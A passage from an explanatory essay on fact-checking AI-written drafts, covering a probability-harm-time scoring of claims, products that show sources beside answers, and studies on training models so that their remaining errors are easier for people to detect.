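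The blogger can delete the statistic instead of checking it, which takes a few seconds and barely affects the post. The blogger will probably publish the wrong designer's name, because the model is confident, the harm is small and the check is slow. But if the guide's number is on the lighthouse authority's website, the blogger may see the right name while looking up the number. A good tool would group claims that one source could settle, because checking the second claim then takes much less time.

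In a documentary script, more of the claims can do serious harm, and correcting one after release may mean recording the narration again. Consider four claims in a script about lead in a town's water:

- Boiling the water makes it safe to drink. With a 10% chance of being wrong, a harm of 100 and a five-minute check, this health advice scores 2.0.
- A doctor describes the first cases in a quotation. With a 30% chance of being wrong, a harm of 20 and a ten-minute check against the recording, it scores 0.6.
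- A former water manager, who is still alive, hid the test results. With a 10% chance of being wrong, a harm of 100 and a 40-minute check, the accusation scores 0.25.
- The reservoir opened in 1931. With a 40% chance of being wrong, a harm of 1 and a two-minute check, the date scores 0.2.

The accusation ranks only just above the date because it takes so long to check. A team with 17 minutes left could check the other three claims and have no time for the accusation. Left unchecked, the accusation has an expected harm of 10 points, compared with 0.4 for the date. The score is useful for ordering the checks but not for deciding what is fit to broadcast, so the team also needs a limit on expected harm (p × h), perhaps 2 points, above which it cuts any unchecked claim. With that limit, the health advice, the quotation and the accusation would all need checking to stay in the script.

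### What current products offer

Several products already put evidence close to the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Consensus, a tool for finding information, and the "Double-check response" feature in Google's Gemini as examples that show evidence in the same window as the answer. Perplexity and Google's AI search link to full sources, as Irons and colleagues note, while Elicit, which extracts details from research papers, shows the matching passages.

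Passages worked well for simple facts in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. But links and passages only shorten a check, so the writer still has to decide which claims are worth checking.

Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, part of its guidance for designers, includes an example, based on Spatharioti and colleagues' study of car comparisons, that marks improbable tokens. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with the system's actual users, but it gives no results from such a test there. The published results for U-Lens, RELIC and InkSync come from research prototypes, so they don't show how many errors people catch with the commercial products.

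### Training models to make easier mistakes

Checking would also take less time if the remaining mistakes were easier to spot. Researchers have tried several ways to train models to write answers that are easier to check. One recent approach is for text about images, where a person can compare each sentence with the picture.

In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,470 judgements from 40 people, who had 15 seconds to find any error in each description. Everyone noticed when a cloudy sky was described as cloudless, but only one person in five noticed when a boat was wrongly described as wooden. The median response to the boat description took 2.3 seconds.

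Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable*, then used such judgements in training. A right answer earns the model 1 point, and a wrong one earns

−c × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of people who judged that item correctly, and c, which the software adjusts during training, scales the penalty. If c is 1, the penalty for a mistake is 0.2 points on an item that 80% of people judge correctly and 0.8 points on an item that only 20% judge correctly. Avoiding the mistakes that people tend to miss therefore improves the model's score the most.

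Ten people then looked for errors in image descriptions without knowing which version of the model wrote them. They found 70% of the original model's errors, 60% of the errors left after ordinary training for accuracy, and 77.2% of those left after the new training. Ordinary training probably made detection harder because it removed a larger share of the obvious errors than of the subtle ones. On the researchers' test questions, it cut wrong answers by 58% where the errors were obvious and by 36% where they were hard to spot.

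After ordinary training, people caught a smaller share of the model's errors, but fewer errors probably got past them because the model was also more accurate. Multiplying each version's error rate on the test questions by the share of errors people missed gives about 12 missed errors per 100 answers for the original model, 9 after ordinary training and 5 after the new training. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from questions and the detection rates from descriptions.

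The method would be harder to apply to a blog post. Anyone can see clouds in a picture, but whether a reader notices that James Orme is the wrong designer depends on what they already know. A version for blog posts would need judgements from people like the editors who will check the drafts, using the editors' usual sources.
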